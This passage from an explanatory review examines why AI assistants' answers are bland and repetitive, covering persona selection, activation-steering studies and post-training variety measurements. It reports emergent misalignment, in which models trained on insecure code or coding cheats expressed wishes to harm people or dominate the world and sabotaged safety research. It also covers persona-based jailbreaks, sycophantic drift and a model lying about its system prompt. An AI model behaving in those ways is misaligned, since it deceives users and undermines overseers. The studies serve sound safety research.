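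Real training also takes many small steps and does not reweigh three tidy characters after every example. More importantly, the application to dull and hedged answers is an inference from the persona selection model, not a result that Marks and colleagues report. They come closest when they discuss what evasive answers might teach a model about the Assistant. Suppose a developer doesn't want the Assistant to reveal its system prompt, the instructions that an operator places before the conversation. Training it to reply that it has no system prompt would keep the secret but also favour personas that lie. Marks and colleagues recommend training it to say that it cannot disclose the contents. For the same reason, they worry that an otherwise warm Assistant that flatly denies having emotions would look like someone hiding them. They say only that the effects of stock disclaimers about emotions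 are unclear, because hardly anyone in the base model's training text talks that way.

### Evidence from narrow training

The best evidence for the persona selection model comes from experiments in which training on a narrow task changed a model's behaviour far outside that task. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned chat models to write insecure code in response to simple programming requests, without warning the user. Afterwards, the models sometimes wrote that they wanted to harm people or take over the world, though nothing in the code mentioned either. Someone who secretly plants security holes is more likely than most people to be malicious, so a model that had inferred such a character would also give malicious answers outside coding.

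Even then, harmful answers remained a minority. In experiments of this kind, they typically make up 20% to 40% of replies to test questions, compared with almost none before the training. A spread over several personas would produce this mixture, but a complete switch to a villain would not.

In later experiments by Betley's group, a model trained to use archaic names for birds began to answer unrelated questions as if it were living in the 19th century, and gave the number of US states as 38. Rewarding old bird names would not obviously teach a model the number of states, but the result would make sense if the training made the model more likely to simulate a 19th-century author, who would use the old names and also count 38 states.

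Marks and colleagues report a similar result with Claude. Training it to cheat on coding tasks also led it to sabotage safety research and express a desire for world domination. Explicitly asking for the cheating during training prevented this wider misbehaviour. Other researchers have found the same with insecure code and call the method inoculation prompting. Marks and colleagues compare training without the request to a child learning to bully, and training with it to a child learning to play a bully in a school play.

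Bayes' rule shows why the request should matter. Suppose a malicious persona has a prior probability of 1% and writes insecure code half the time without being asked, while a conscientious one does so 0.5% of the time. One piece of unrequested insecure code raises the probability of the malicious persona to about 50%. If the user asked for insecure code, both personas would usually write it, so the probability stays near 1%. The model learns to give the same answer in both cases, so a theory based only on the answers would have trouble explaining why the request matters.

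A model can also learn how a character behaves from descriptions, without examples of its speech. Berglund and colleagues (2023) trained a model on many paraphrases of the sentence that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When they then told the model to answer as Pangolin, it wrote in German, though the training data contained no German answers from Pangolin. Web pages that describe chatbots as cautious and bland could therefore help make later chatbots cautious and bland, even if the training data contains no chatbot output.

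This evidence supports the general mechanism, but malice and a 19th-century outlook are much more striking traits than dullness. To test hedging in the same way, researchers could fine-tune a model on noncommittal answers to a few disputed questions, then count how many different jokes and stories it produces. In a second version, the user in each training example would ask for a noncommittal answer. If the jokes and stories became less varied only in the first version, a change of character would be the most natural explanation. If they became equally less varied in both, imitation of a few similar answers would be enough to explain the result.

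The inferred character cannot simply be timid, because Zhou and colleagues found that chat models rarely express uncertainty about facts. A press officer who states facts confidently and avoids opinions would fit better. But this character fits partly because it was chosen after seeing the data, and researchers who can invent a new character for each finding can explain any result. The theory becomes testable when they name the character first and then predict how it will behave on a task they haven't tried. They can also look for the character in the network's internal activity. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) reports a direction in this activity that tracks how far a model is in its Assistant role.

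### A character with gaps

If post-training selects a character, the result depends on how much the training data reveal about that character. In *the void*, a long essay on language models, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist (2025) argues that these data reveal very little. The first developers asked base models to play a kind of AI that did not yet exist. They specified that it should be helpful, honest and harmless, but left most of its personality undefined. Models have since filled in the rest, partly from whatever people write about language models.

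One commenter under *the void* illustrates the problem with the task of writing dialogue for an alien called a xyzzy. You might know a good deal about its planet, climate and evolution, but not its favourite video game or how it reacts to teasing, so you would invent something plausible and build on that. Claude seems to have filled gaps in the same way. The researcher Guive Assadi has collected preferences that Claude reports, including *The Godfather* as its favourite film, and nobody at Anthropic is known to have chosen that film for it.

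Gaps in the Assistant's description could explain why it is bland. If training establishes only that the speaker must be helpful to everyone and offend no one, a model can reasonably infer a character with the manner of a customer service agent. Understanding AI's *The many masks LLMs wear* describes the character that developers typically train for as a "friendly and mild-mannered assistant".

They are worse at explaining why answers repeat. If nothing in the training data settles the xyzzy's favourite game, a hundred writers will invent many different games, and a model that samples from the possibilities should do the same. A blank by itself should leave the base model's variety intact, so something else must favour one way of filling it for the answers to narrow. Text from earlier chatbots could do that, since it shows later models how assistants usually answer. Reward training could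 too, if raters slightly prefer one of the answers.

*Humans Are Voids Too*, Grace Kind's (2025) reply to the essay, argues that people also improvise characters, and that someone who speaks as "themselves" is speaking as a character they have chosen. If so, improvisation cannot be what makes the Assistant dull, because many people improvise without being dull. The particular material the model draws on must matter more.

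### How much post-training leaves open

Several replies to the essay dispute how far the base model's expectations survive post-training. In the comments under *the void*, Hubinger, who works at Anthropic, agreed with nearly all of the essay but rejected the worry that writing about dangerous AI helps to create it. He imagined a base model with only two personas, one good and one bad. More discussion of AI risk in the training text might shift the balance between them by a couple of bits, but he argued that the effect of post-training is many orders of magnitude larger and would outweigh that shift.

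The spokesperson example lends this some support. A single hedged answer changed the odds between spokesperson and expert by a factor of twenty, while two bits change the odds by a factor of four. But another commenter replied that post-training can only separate characters that behave differently in training. Many possible characters would give acceptable answers to all the training requests, and the base model's expectations decide among those. Under the formula, if two personas are equally likely to give each training answer, the odds between them stay the same no matter how many examples the developer adds. A polite, thoughtful expert and a timid assistant who is polite out of fear might both give acceptable answers throughout training. They would differ when a user asks for something the training never covered, such as a nasty limerick.

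The forum post *Jan's shortform* criticises the essay more broadly. It says that the simulator idea is productive for base models but doesn't describe well what post-training does to them. The post adds that it is tempting to treat post-training as merely strengthening some circuits and weakening others, because the whole theory would then still apply.

The main reason to doubt this view is reinforcement learning. A commenter called Charlie returned to the over-optimised model whose stories all ended at a wedding party. Such a model doesn't need to keep inferring what kind of story it is in, because it can treat the wedding as given and generate text that leads there. Most of the machinery for steering a story comes from base training, and reinforcement learning only has to make the model more confident about where the author is heading. Charlie suggested that, if the Assistant works this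 way, it is more like a character with a fixed destination than a blank that the model fills in by inference. This would also reconcile the first and third explanations, since reward training would produce the narrowness and base training would produce the character.

The same thread contains a dispute over flattery, which could come from either source. Charlie had blamed reinforcement learning for chat models' tendency to tell users what they want to hear. A reply cited studies in which models already had this tendency and reinforcement learning increased it little. In one study, a thousand steps of RLHF changed the measure by less than 5%. Charlie accepted much of this and concluded from the studies that post-training increases some kinds of flattery in some models, but has little or even the opposite effect elsewhere. Another participant still thought that OpenAI's 2025 model was unusually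 flattering because of reinforcement learning, since developers had begun to optimise directly for users' approval. The source of a trait can thus depend on the model and the year, and the same may well be true of hedging.

### Writing a fuller character

If the problem is that the character is only partly defined, developers could define it more fully. In a reply under *the void*, nostalgebraist argues that developers always create a character with some set of traits, whether they mean to or not, and that those who don't see it this way do it more carelessly. The proposal is that developers imagine in detail a character they would want to have around and make every part of training consistent with it, with no separate stage that pushes the model towards helpfulness and harmlessness. A well-drawn character would be helpful because helpfulness is part of its personality, and its refusals would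 be as predictable as those of a friend whose principles you know.

Anthropic has gone furthest in this direction. Its training already includes a stage called character training, which nostalgebraist considers the right basic approach and would make the main or only stage. Anthropic also describes Claude's constitution, the document with the rules against needless caveats, as partly an attempt to create a new archetype for an AI assistant that post-training then draws out. Some of the traits it wants, such as comfort with being switched off or having no lasting memory, are rare in fiction. A base model can't select a persona that hardly appears in its training text, so the blog recommends adding stories about such AIs. An experiment by Tice and colleagues (2026) suggests this can work. Adding more descriptions of well-behaved AIs to base training made models behave better after post-training,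 and adding more descriptions of badly behaved ones had the opposite effect.

A commenter under *the void* suggests that developers deliberately keep the Assistant's specification sparse because they feel entitled to remove what is obviously bad, but much less entitled to choose a personality for a character that talks to everyone. On this account, the Assistant's blandness, like its reticence about politics, comes partly from the developers' restraint.

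Another participant in that discussion proposed a way to test whether weak writing is to blame. Developers could train a model to be a real person who was certainly a coherent character, such as Abraham Lincoln, by rewarding answers consistent with what Lincoln wrote. If the Lincoln model lacked some of the Assistant's faults, those faults would probably come from the way the Assistant was written. The closest trial so far is a bot that nostalgebraist fine-tuned on their own blog, but it ran on GPT-2 and similarly weak models, and nostalgebraist doesn't regard it as a clean experiment.

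A fuller character would not necessarily give more varied answers. Lincoln had settled opinions and a recognisable style, and a faithful imitation of him would keep repeating both. An Assistant that always names *The Godfather* as its favourite film is less bland than one that declines to name a film, but its answers are no more varied. Blandness and repetition can therefore need different fixes, and a developer who reduces blandness may make repetition worse.

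In *llm assistant personas seem increasingly incoherent (some subjective observations)*, nostalgebraist (2026) finds older chat models strikingly "mode-collapsed" next to Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The older models' text was more generic, with more uniform sentences, and seemed perfunctory. The newer models change direction more often, but their personalities seem less coherent. Both differences would be expected if a tightly defined character had kept the older models' output consistent, and longer post-training had since made that character less defined. However, these are one reader's impressions, and the models also differ in size, training data and much else.

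## What kind of character shows up inside the network

Lu and colleagues recorded the internal activity of three chat models while the models played hundreds of roles and while they answered normally. The researchers wanted to see which roles the Assistant most resembles.

### Directions for character traits

A network processes text in layers. At each token, every layer passes a list of several thousand numbers, called activations, to the next. Researchers treat this list as a point in a space with one dimension per number. A direction in this space is a fixed pattern of increases and decreases across the list, and some directions correspond to recognisable features of the text, such as rudeness.

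Persona vectors, which Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025, are directions that correspond to character traits. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, explain how researchers find one. To get the vector for "evil", they prompt a model to answer questions as an evil character and then as a harmless one. A second model scores the answers, and the researchers keep only coherent ones that show the intended trait. They then average the activations over each set and subtract:

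v = h̄(evil) − h̄(harmless)

Here h̄ is the average activation. Both sets contain answers to the same questions, so the subtraction removes most of the subject matter's effect and leaves mainly the trait.

Researchers can monitor a model by measuring how far its activations lie along the vector v. They can also steer the model by adding a multiple of v to its activations as it writes. If this makes its answers more malicious, the direction helps cause the behaviour. However, *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) reports that steering one behaviour significantly changed another in 33% to 50% of the pairs tested. Most of these side effects followed a single pattern, in which answers became more elaborate or more terse.

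### Where the Assistant lies among 275 roles

Lu and colleagues studied Google's Gemma 2 27B, Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. With help from Claude, they listed 275 roles, from editor and gamer to oracle and ghost. Claude also wrote five system prompts for each role and 240 questions that different characters would answer differently, such as what they think of people who take credit for others' work. Combining every prompt with every question gave 1,200 responses per role. A judge model sorted these by whether the chat model had taken on the role fully, partly or not at all. The researchers then averaged the activations from a middle layer separately for full and partial role-play.

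They then applied principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which a set of points varies most, then the perpendicular direction that accounts for most of the remaining variation, and so on. In all three models, the first component ran from dramatic or fantastical figures, such as the bard, trickster and ghost, to roles like evaluator, reviewer and consultant. The order of the roles along this component was very similar across the models, with correlations above 0.92, but the later components matched less well.

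To place the Assistant, the researchers asked the same 240 questions without assigning a role. The Assistant was near one extreme of the first component, only 0.03 from the end of a scale where the two most extreme roles are at 0 and 1. On each of the next nine components, it was at least 0.27 from either end. The table lists the roles and traits whose activations were most and least similar to the Assistant's.

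| Model | Most similar roles | Least similar roles | Most similar traits | Least similar traits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | generalist, witness, specialist, synthesizer, summarizer | fool, zealot, poet, hoarder, narcissist | calm, methodical, structuralist, moderate, conscientious | poetic, petty, zealous, romantic, disorganized |
| Qwen 3 32B | interpreter, generalist, facilitator, collaborator, moderator | poet, leviathan, pirate, comedian, eldritch | pensive, educational, meticulous, earnest, generous | flippant, impulsive, nonchalant, irreverent, goofy |
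| Llama 3.3 70B | generalist, interpreter, synthesizer, teacher, reviewer | procrastinator, fool, hoarder, narcissist, zealot | strategic, patient, diplomatic, generous, supportive | edgy, petty, irreverent, sarcastic, flippant |

For their later experiments, Lu and colleagues defined the Assistant Axis more directly, as the Assistant's average activation minus the average over all the fully played roles. This axis points in much the same direction as the first component, with a cosine similarity above 0.71 in the middle layer.

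### How bland the Assistant is

Many of the roles nearest the Assistant involve summarising, interpreting or reviewing other people's material. The poet, the zealot and the comedian, who would bring strong views or a strong style of their own, are far away. The nearby traits include calm, moderate and diplomatic, and a speaker with these traits would plausibly give balanced opinions and tell safe jokes. But they also include pensive, generous and supportive, which would suit a good teacher just as well, so "bland" is only one reading of these lists and a rather unkind one.

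The lists also reflect what the researchers and Claude chose to include. The axis compares the Assistant with the average role, and so many of the roles are figures like ghosts, bards and leviathans that almost any ordinary speaker might look like the opposite of that average. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026) provide a partial check in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*. They rebuilt Qwen's axis from a random 30 of the roles and 50 of the questions, and its cosine similarity with the original was 0.964. The exact sample therefore has little effect on the axis, but a random sample keeps any slant in the full list.

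Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026) found similar traits in models' default behaviour using a different method. In *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, they scored Qwen3-8B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b on 53 traits, with and without steering. They counted a trait as natural if the model's ordinary answers scored at least 70 out of 100 and steering added no more than 10 points. Patience, gentleness, peacekeeping and epistemic humility were natural in both models. Playful creativity was not, although steering could bring it out. Of all the traits, hyperbole increased most under steering.

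This also suggests that the default speaker is mild, but some of the questions invited mildness. One came from a child asking whether 30 is bigger than 13, which calls for patience more than wit. The judge was gpt-oss-20b, one of the two models being tested, so it also graded its own answers. The traits came from published work in fields such as psychology and education, which makes the list less arbitrary, though researchers still chose it.

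None of this measures how varied the answers are, because Lu and colleagues built the axis from averages. A model that told one mild joke fifty times could have nearly the same average as a model that told fifty different mild jokes. To connect the axis with mode collapse, someone would have to steer a model along it, draw many answers to the same request at each setting, and measure how varied they are, for example with the Vendi score.

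A prompting experiment gives a hint of what such a test might find. In *Breaking Homogeneity* (2026), assigning random personas to a model raised its diversity score on a creative task from 1.42 to 1.54, while personas optimised for diversity raised it to 2.53. Replacing the default character therefore added little variety unless the new characters were well chosen.

### The axis before post-training

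Lu and colleagues also tested whether post-training had created the axis. They gave Gemma's base model the role-played responses written by its chat version, repeated the analysis, and found nearly identical components. The base model therefore already represents the difference between a consultant's prose and a bard's when it processes them, but the test doesn't show which it would write by default.

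The researchers steered two base models, Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B, with axes taken from their chat versions. They had the models complete each of several openings, such as "My job is to" and "I would describe myself as", 400 times at each steering strength. Steering towards the Assistant produced more speakers who were therapists or consultants and fewer who had a religious calling. The speakers more often called themselves friendly, kind or helpful. Gemma's speakers less often described themselves as energetic or outgoing, and Llama's less often described themselves as creative or curious. These declines are the closest the study comes to direct evidence of dullness, though each appeared in only one model.

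The researchers conclude that the axis comes mainly from helpful human characters in the base model, and that post-training adds associations such as being an AI. This fits the persona selection model. Moskvoretskii and colleagues traced persona vectors at 17 points in the base training of the smaller Olmo 3 model. Usable vectors had appeared by 0.22% of the way through that training. Even these early vectors could steer the finished chat model, although their cosine similarity to the final versions was only about 0.3. The traits developed at different rates, and humour had barely emerged by the end, whereas evil levelled off early.

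The study also compared the stages of post-training. After SFT, only the impoliteness vector had less effect. The effects of the evil and sycophancy (flattering agreement) vectors fell at the DPO stage, and RLVR changed little. In this model, then, most of the suppression of unwanted traits came from preference data. The study covered only four traits, which did not include caution or blandness.

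### Steering away from the Assistant

A developer might try to make a mild Assistant livelier by steering the model away from the Assistant end of the axis, but this can also change what the model claims to be. Lu and colleagues tested such steering with 50 roles that resemble the Assistant, such as lawyer and debugger. A chat model given one of these roles normally still identifies itself as a language model. When the researchers gave Qwen the debugger role, steered it away from the Assistant and asked for its name, it replied that it was Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience. Llama invented human and nonhuman identities about equally often, and Gemma more often invented nonhuman ones.

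With stronger steering, the models often wrote mystical, theatrical prose whatever the question was. The far end of the axis therefore seems to be something like the average of many dramatic characters, rather than a wittier assistant. That average is no more useful than the default Assistant for writing a good poem about coffee.

Steering towards the Assistant made models less likely to comply when a user assigned them a persona to elicit harmful answers. The models usually engaged with the question but redirected it to something harmless. Refusals rose only slightly, and only in some models, so the Assistant end of the axis isn't simply a tendency to refuse.

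### Persona drift and activation capping

A model can also move along the axis without anyone steering it, which Lu and colleagues call persona drift. In each of four areas, they ran 100 conversations of up to 15 turns, with other models playing the users. The chat models stayed near the Assistant when helping with code or writing, but moved away when users discussed emotional problems, pressed them about their own nature, or asked for a distinctive authorial voice.

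The user's latest message accounted for between 53% and 77% of the variation in a model's position on the axis, but only 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous answer. Drift therefore looks more like a response to whatever the user has just written than a gradual loss of character.

In one simulated conversation, Qwen at first hedged about whether it was aware. The user kept objecting, and Qwen eventually called the user a "pioneer of the new kind of mind", even though the user had mentioned that relatives were worried. Qwen's hedged answers were better than its later ones, but the hedging disappeared as the model moved away from the Assistant persona, which suggests that hedging is part of that character.

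To limit drift, the researchers used activation capping, which changes the activations only when they fall too far from the Assistant:

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here h is the list of activations, v is the Assistant Axis scaled to length 1, ⟨h, v⟩ is how far h lies along that axis, and τ is the threshold. If τ is 5 and ⟨h, v⟩ is 2, the minimum is −3, so the formula moves the activations 3 units towards the Assistant. If ⟨h, v⟩ is 6, the minimum is 0 and nothing changes.

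Lu and colleagues set the threshold near the Assistant's typical position and applied the cap to 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. The cap reduced harmful responses to persona-based attacks by nearly 60%, or roughly 50% according to Anthropic's summary. When they replayed the conversation about awareness with the cap on, Qwen kept hedging. Scores on four benchmarks held up, but these tested instruction-following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence, so capping could have made stories or poems duller without affecting the scores.

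Coding may not keep a model in character as reliably as these results suggest. Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ContextEcho*, copied real coding sessions at various points and asked the model an unrelated question, such as which programming language it liked best. A model that says it has no preferences in a fresh chat might choose Python after a long session. The researchers rated how Assistant-like the answers were on a scale from 0 to 3. After one long session, 17 of 23 models scored at least 0.30 points lower than they did after meaningless filler text of the same length.

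Lu and colleagues tracked activations in short, simulated conversations, while Ding and colleagues judged the wording of answers after long, real ones. The two measures may not change together, since steering along one axis did not restore the Assistant's manner when Ding and colleagues tried it. The size of the effect is also uncertain. Across 57 sessions, Ding and colleagues' main judge model found an average drop of only 0.165 points, and other judges disagreed even about its direction. But the example shows that a model can disclaim all preferences in one context and readily state one in another.

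### The Assistant as a point of reference

*The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (Asvin G., 2026) studies the Assistant through a model's ability to recognise its own writing. Llama 3.1 70B wrote one-sentence summaries of 30 news articles in the voice of each of 22 personas, including a librarian, a pirate and a dragon. The same model, playing one of these personas or the plain Assistant, then read the summaries and judged whether it had written them.

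As the Assistant, the model labeled 89% of the librarian's summaries and 5% of the pirate's as its own. The further a persona's activations were from the Assistant's, the less often the model labeled that persona's text as its own, with a correlation of −0.88. This matches which characters the axis places close to the Assistant. The model also labeled the base model's summaries as its own but rejected nearly all of those written by people, so the Assistant's voice is more than plain prose.

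The more distinctive personas behaved differently. What best predicted whether the pirate, say, would claim a text was

H_Assistant(text) − H_pirate(text)

where H is the average entropy of the model's next-token predictions as it reads. The difference is positive when the text is more predictable to the model as the pirate than as the Assistant. G. then replaced the Assistant in this formula with each of the other personas. For seven of the eight most distinctive readers, the Assistant was among the three best references out of 23. For personas close to the Assistant, it was one of the worst.

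G. suggests that a model playing a role weighs whether its character or the Assistant wrote the text. If so, the model can still use the Assistant as a standard of comparison while playing someone else. The evidence comes from correlations in one model, and G. calls the proposed mechanism speculative.

### What role-played characters keep

If the Assistant remains available during role-play, parts of it should show up in the activations of other characters. *Many Are My Names* (Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) looked for these parts with sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that break activations down into a small number of active features, many of which people can interpret. The paper compared about 42,500 responses in which Gemma 3 4B answered as the Assistant, played one of four characters (a janitor, an English teacher, a factory robot and a dog called Poppy) or wrote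 a story.

Amplifying a few features made other speakers behave like the Assistant, for example by offering help or comforting the user. One of these features, which made the model validate the user's feelings, was active in at least 99.5% of responses from the Assistant and from every role-played character, including the dog. Characters in stories almost entirely lacked such features. The role-played characters mostly added features for their own style and subject matter, and two more for what the researchers call immersive simulation mode.

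This complicates the single-axis picture. A role can lie far from the Assistant on the axis and still keep much of the Assistant's character, because the distance may reflect what the role adds. This overlap could also explain why random personas added so little variety in *Breaking Homogeneity*. If the model there worked the same way, it would still have made many of the Assistant's usual choices while talking like a pirate.

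The two accounts agree well on drift. Immersive mode was usually inactive when Gemma answered as the Assistant, but one of its features was active in 23% of responses to users who expressed stress and 16% of responses to angry users. The model then sometimes became theatrical, as Lu and colleagues' models did when they were far from the Assistant persona. In a smaller Llama model, the same shift happened gradually over several turns.

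The researchers found no feature that gave a speaker only the Assistant's style. They attribute that style to the absence of immersive mode, so the Assistant's plainness may be how the model writes when nothing makes its prose more vivid. However, they kept fewer than 1% of the features active at the positions they examined, so they could have discarded a style feature.

### One Assistant or several

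The studies so far used English. Yoo and colleagues extracted Qwen 3 32B's Assistant Axis separately in 31 languages, using machine translations of the prompts and questions. Cosine similarity with the English axis averaged 0.743, ranging from 0.911 for Spanish to 0.378 for Swahili. Two separate extractions had a similarity of 0.969 in English and 0.886 in Swahili, so random variation explains little of the difference between languages.

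Languages with more pages on the web generally had axes closer to the English axis. Chinese was an exception. Its axis had a cosine of only 0.621 with the English one, despite the language's large presence online. It was also the longest axis, so the Assistant and the other roles were further apart in Chinese than in any other language. Alibaba is a Chinese company, and Yoo and colleagues suggest the Chinese Assistant may have an extra component, such as stricter rule-following on political topics. They could not test this without the training data.

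Some of the axis's meaning carried over to other languages. In 26 languages, the token that best matched the Assistant's end of the axis was "recommendations" or "policies". But in every language except English, the Assistant's normal position fell below the capping threshold set in English. Using that threshold everywhere would therefore alter ordinary answers in 30 languages, but not typical English ones.

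Machine translation and the judge model may have added errors, especially in languages with little training text, but these differences still make it risky to describe the Assistant's character from English alone. A model that simulates a calm generalist in English may simulate a somewhat different speaker in Swahili, and Yoo and colleagues did not test whether that speaker is less bland.

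## Whether the method or the data removes the variety

The three explanations predict that a model will lose variety under different conditions. If reward training is the main cause, most of the loss should come during DPO and reinforcement learning, and a base model trained directly with reinforcement learning should narrow too. If the model picks up its habits from data, the loss should be largest where the data are narrow, and the same method should remove less variety when the data are broader. If the model infers a character, the loss should begin with SFT, when the model is first trained on many of the Assistant's answers, and should extend to tasks unlike the training examples.

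The predictions of the data and character explanations overlap, because SFT examples give the model text to imitate and also show it what the Assistant is like. A large loss of variety during SFT would rule out reward training as the only cause, but it would fit both other explanations.

### Three routes from one base model

Karouzos and colleagues ran the most thorough test, comparing 13 versions of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model. All of them come from one base model, by three routes called Think, Instruct and RL-Zero. Think went through SFT on reasoning traces from two teacher models, then DPO, then RLVR. Instruct went through the same three stages with different data. Its 2.2 million SFT examples contain no reasoning traces and come from several sources, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1. The six RL-Zero models skipped SFT and DPO.

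Each model wrote 16 answers to every prompt in 15 tasks, which ranged from summaries and programs to stories and questions about contested values. The table gives the average embedding distance between answers to the same prompt, as a percentage of the base model's.

| Route | Change at SFT | Change at DPO | Change at reinforcement learning | Left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
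| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

Instruct's SFT started from Think's SFT model, which retained only 38% of the base model's variety. Training on the broader examples raised that to 62%. SFT therefore removed variety with one dataset and restored some of it with another, which is hard to explain if the method alone decides the outcome.

DPO reduced variety far more in Instruct than in Think. This is partly because Think had less variety left, but its proportional loss was also smaller, at about a tenth compared with more than a third for Instruct. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that once a model has narrowed, its preferred and rejected answers are so alike that DPO has little difference to amplify. The preference data also differed, since only Instruct's included longer conversations and pairs judged by a GPT model.

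Think and Instruct still finished with almost the same level of variety. Broader SFT data delayed the loss of variety without reducing it much, so a developer who broadens only the SFT examples may lose the benefit at the next stage. This supports the reward explanation more than the SFT figures alone do. It also fits the character explanation, because the same developer meant both training routes to produce a helpful assistant.

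### What the RL-Zero models can show

RL-Zero kept 93% of the variety, but that is weak evidence that reward training is harmless. RLVR rewards all correct answers equally, so the optimum keeps their original proportions, and raters' tastes have no influence.

Most of the RL-Zero models had also changed very little. They solved between 50% and 61% of grade-school maths problems at the first attempt, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for Think. A judge model rated their stories about as highly as the base model's. A model that behaves much like the base model will naturally keep its variety.

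One RL-Zero model did change a great deal after longer training on code, solving 66.5% of the problems in the HumanEval programming test at the first attempt, up from 1.6%. The structure of its correct programs stayed about as varied as the base model's, with an average distance of 0.58 compared with 0.59, but the embedding distance between them fell from 0.12 to 0.07. Whether this counts as narrowing depends on the measure, but any loss was far smaller than the loss at SFT.

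During reinforcement learning after SFT, Think regained a little variety, although its training had no KL penalty. Instruct lost 37% of the base model's variety on grade-school maths at that stage. Sinha and colleagues' equation would predict Instruct's loss if one correct method was already more common than the others, but it would not predict Think's small gain.

### New words for the same story

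On story prompts, the wording became more varied while the meaning narrowed, a pattern Gwern had warned of. Karouzos and colleagues counted the distinct sequences of one to five words in each set of answers, adjusted for length. This score rose from 0.23 in the base model to 0.80 in Think. The embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20, and the Vendi score fell from 6.9 to 2.6, so the 16 stories had less variety than three completely different ones would.

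Part of the rise in wording variety may come from the base model repeating itself. Base models tend to get stuck in loops at low temperatures, and repetitive text scores low on this measure. All the answers compared here were generated at a temperature of 0.6. At 1.0, the base model's wording score on stories rose to 0.36. On some other tasks, including grade-school maths, post-training reduced the variety of wording as well.

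Answers to questions about contested values lost even more variety, with Think's embedding distance falling by 78%. Yet when a classifier checked the answers for logical agreement, Think's contradicted each other slightly more than they supported each other, while Instruct's did not. An Assistant with settled opinions shouldn't contradict itself, so Think may have become uniform in style but not in opinion. However, the classifier matched sentences only by their position in each answer, and Karouzos and colleagues could not tell a real range of opinion from incoherence.

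They also tested whether Think's written reasoning caused the narrowing. If the model settles on an answer while reasoning, before the visible reply begins, then skipping the reasoning should bring variety back. They made Think skip it by starting each reply with an empty reasoning section. On grade-school maths, the embedding distance barely changed, from 0.051 to 0.052, and accuracy fell by 18 percentage points. They conclude that suppressing the reasoning did not restore variety and that the narrowing is in the model's weights.

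That is true of most tasks but not of summaries. On summaries of Reddit posts, the distance doubled from 0.161 to 0.323, close to the base model's 0.353, and it also rose on both sets of news summaries. But the summaries also got worse. Think's Reddit summaries beat the reference summaries in 38% of comparisons with reasoning and only 12.5% without it. Much of the recovered variety may therefore have been in poor summaries.

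### Losing wrong answers and losing good ones

Karouzos and colleagues measured how much of the lost variety came from removing wrong answers by comparing the distance between all answers with the distance between correct ones on six tasks. On MBPP, a set of short programming problems, the distance between all answers fell from 0.291 in the base model to 0.089 in Think, a drop of 0.202. The distance between correct answers fell from 0.196 to 0.064, a drop of 0.132. By these figures, about 65% of the loss was narrowing among correct answers, and the other 35% came from removing wrong ones.

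The paper puts the real narrowing on MBPP at 38%, which doesn't match its own table. It gives 83% for instructions about format, 57% to 64% for mathematics and less than 10% for HumanEval. All these figures are rough, because the base model's correct answers come only from prompts where it succeeded at least twice, which are probably the easier ones.

Variety in errors can be useful. When the base model answers each grade-school maths problem 16 times and the most common answer is used, its accuracy rises from 56% to about 80%, because its wrong answers vary and its right ones agree. Think is still the better model, but it gains only 0.4 points from the same procedure.

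Stories have no correct answers, so nobody can split their loss of variety this way. A judge model preferred Think's and Instruct's stories to the base model's in more than 97% of comparisons, so some of what disappeared was presumably bad writing. The rest of the loss matters most to someone who wants several different stories, but the study can't show how large it is.

The experiment has other limits. All 13 models are small, and all used the same sampling setting. Lowering the temperature from 1.0 to 0.6 reduced the base model's embedding distance by only 11% on average, but the researchers did not repeat this check on the chat models. The two SFT datasets also differed in several ways, including the number of teachers, the presence of reasoning and the mix of subjects. The results therefore show that the data matter, but not which feature matters most.

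### The same stages in OLMo 2

Khoriaty and colleagues tested the previous model family, OLMo 2, using their measure of how surprising an answer remains after a base model has read the others. They drew ten answers per prompt at a temperature of 1 from the base model and from the versions after SFT, DPO and RLVR. They cut the answers to equal length and dropped prompts with very short answers, leaving 150 general requests and 39 prompts chosen to invite variety.

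On the general requests, the score fell from 0.481 to 0.329 after SFT, 0.286 after DPO and 0.281 after RLVR, so SFT accounted for about three quarters of the total loss. On the prompts that invited variety, SFT accounted for a little under two thirds and DPO for about a third. Khoriaty and colleagues describe the drops at SFT and DPO as statistically significant on both sets, but their table gives a p-value of 1.0 for DPO on the general requests, which contradicts this.

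This matches the Olmo 3 finding that SFT can cause most of the loss of variety and that RLVR adds little to it after DPO. The measure was different and the temperature higher, so the Olmo 3 result is less likely to depend on either choice. But the base model received the bare prompt while the others received it in a chat format, so the format may explain some of the drop at SFT.

Earlier researchers had attributed the loss of variety to the reward stage. Kirk and colleagues (2023) found that RLHF made summaries less varied than SFT did. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* notes that they found no meaningful difference for instruction-following. O'Mahony and colleagues (2024) attributed the loss in creative tasks to the reward stage. These findings need not conflict with the Olmo results. If broad SFT data leave a model with a lot of variety, the reward stage has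 more to remove, as it did with Instruct.

### Fine-tuning that restores variety

Since SFT moves a model's variety towards that of its data, it can also make a narrow model more varied. One experiment in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* used four small chat models and three large opinion surveys. Each prompt described a demographic group and asked a survey question. The researchers divided the chance that two of the model's answers would match by the chance that the answers of two real respondents from the group would match. A ratio of 1 means the model is as varied as the people, and a higher ratio means it is less varied.

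Three of the four models started with median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. After about 3,000 training examples, all four had ratios within 10% of 1 on all three surveys. On programming problems, where two started too varied, training moved all four towards the human level of variety.

The paper also proves a limit on how wrong the variety can be:

|C_model − C_people| ≤ √KL(people ‖ model)

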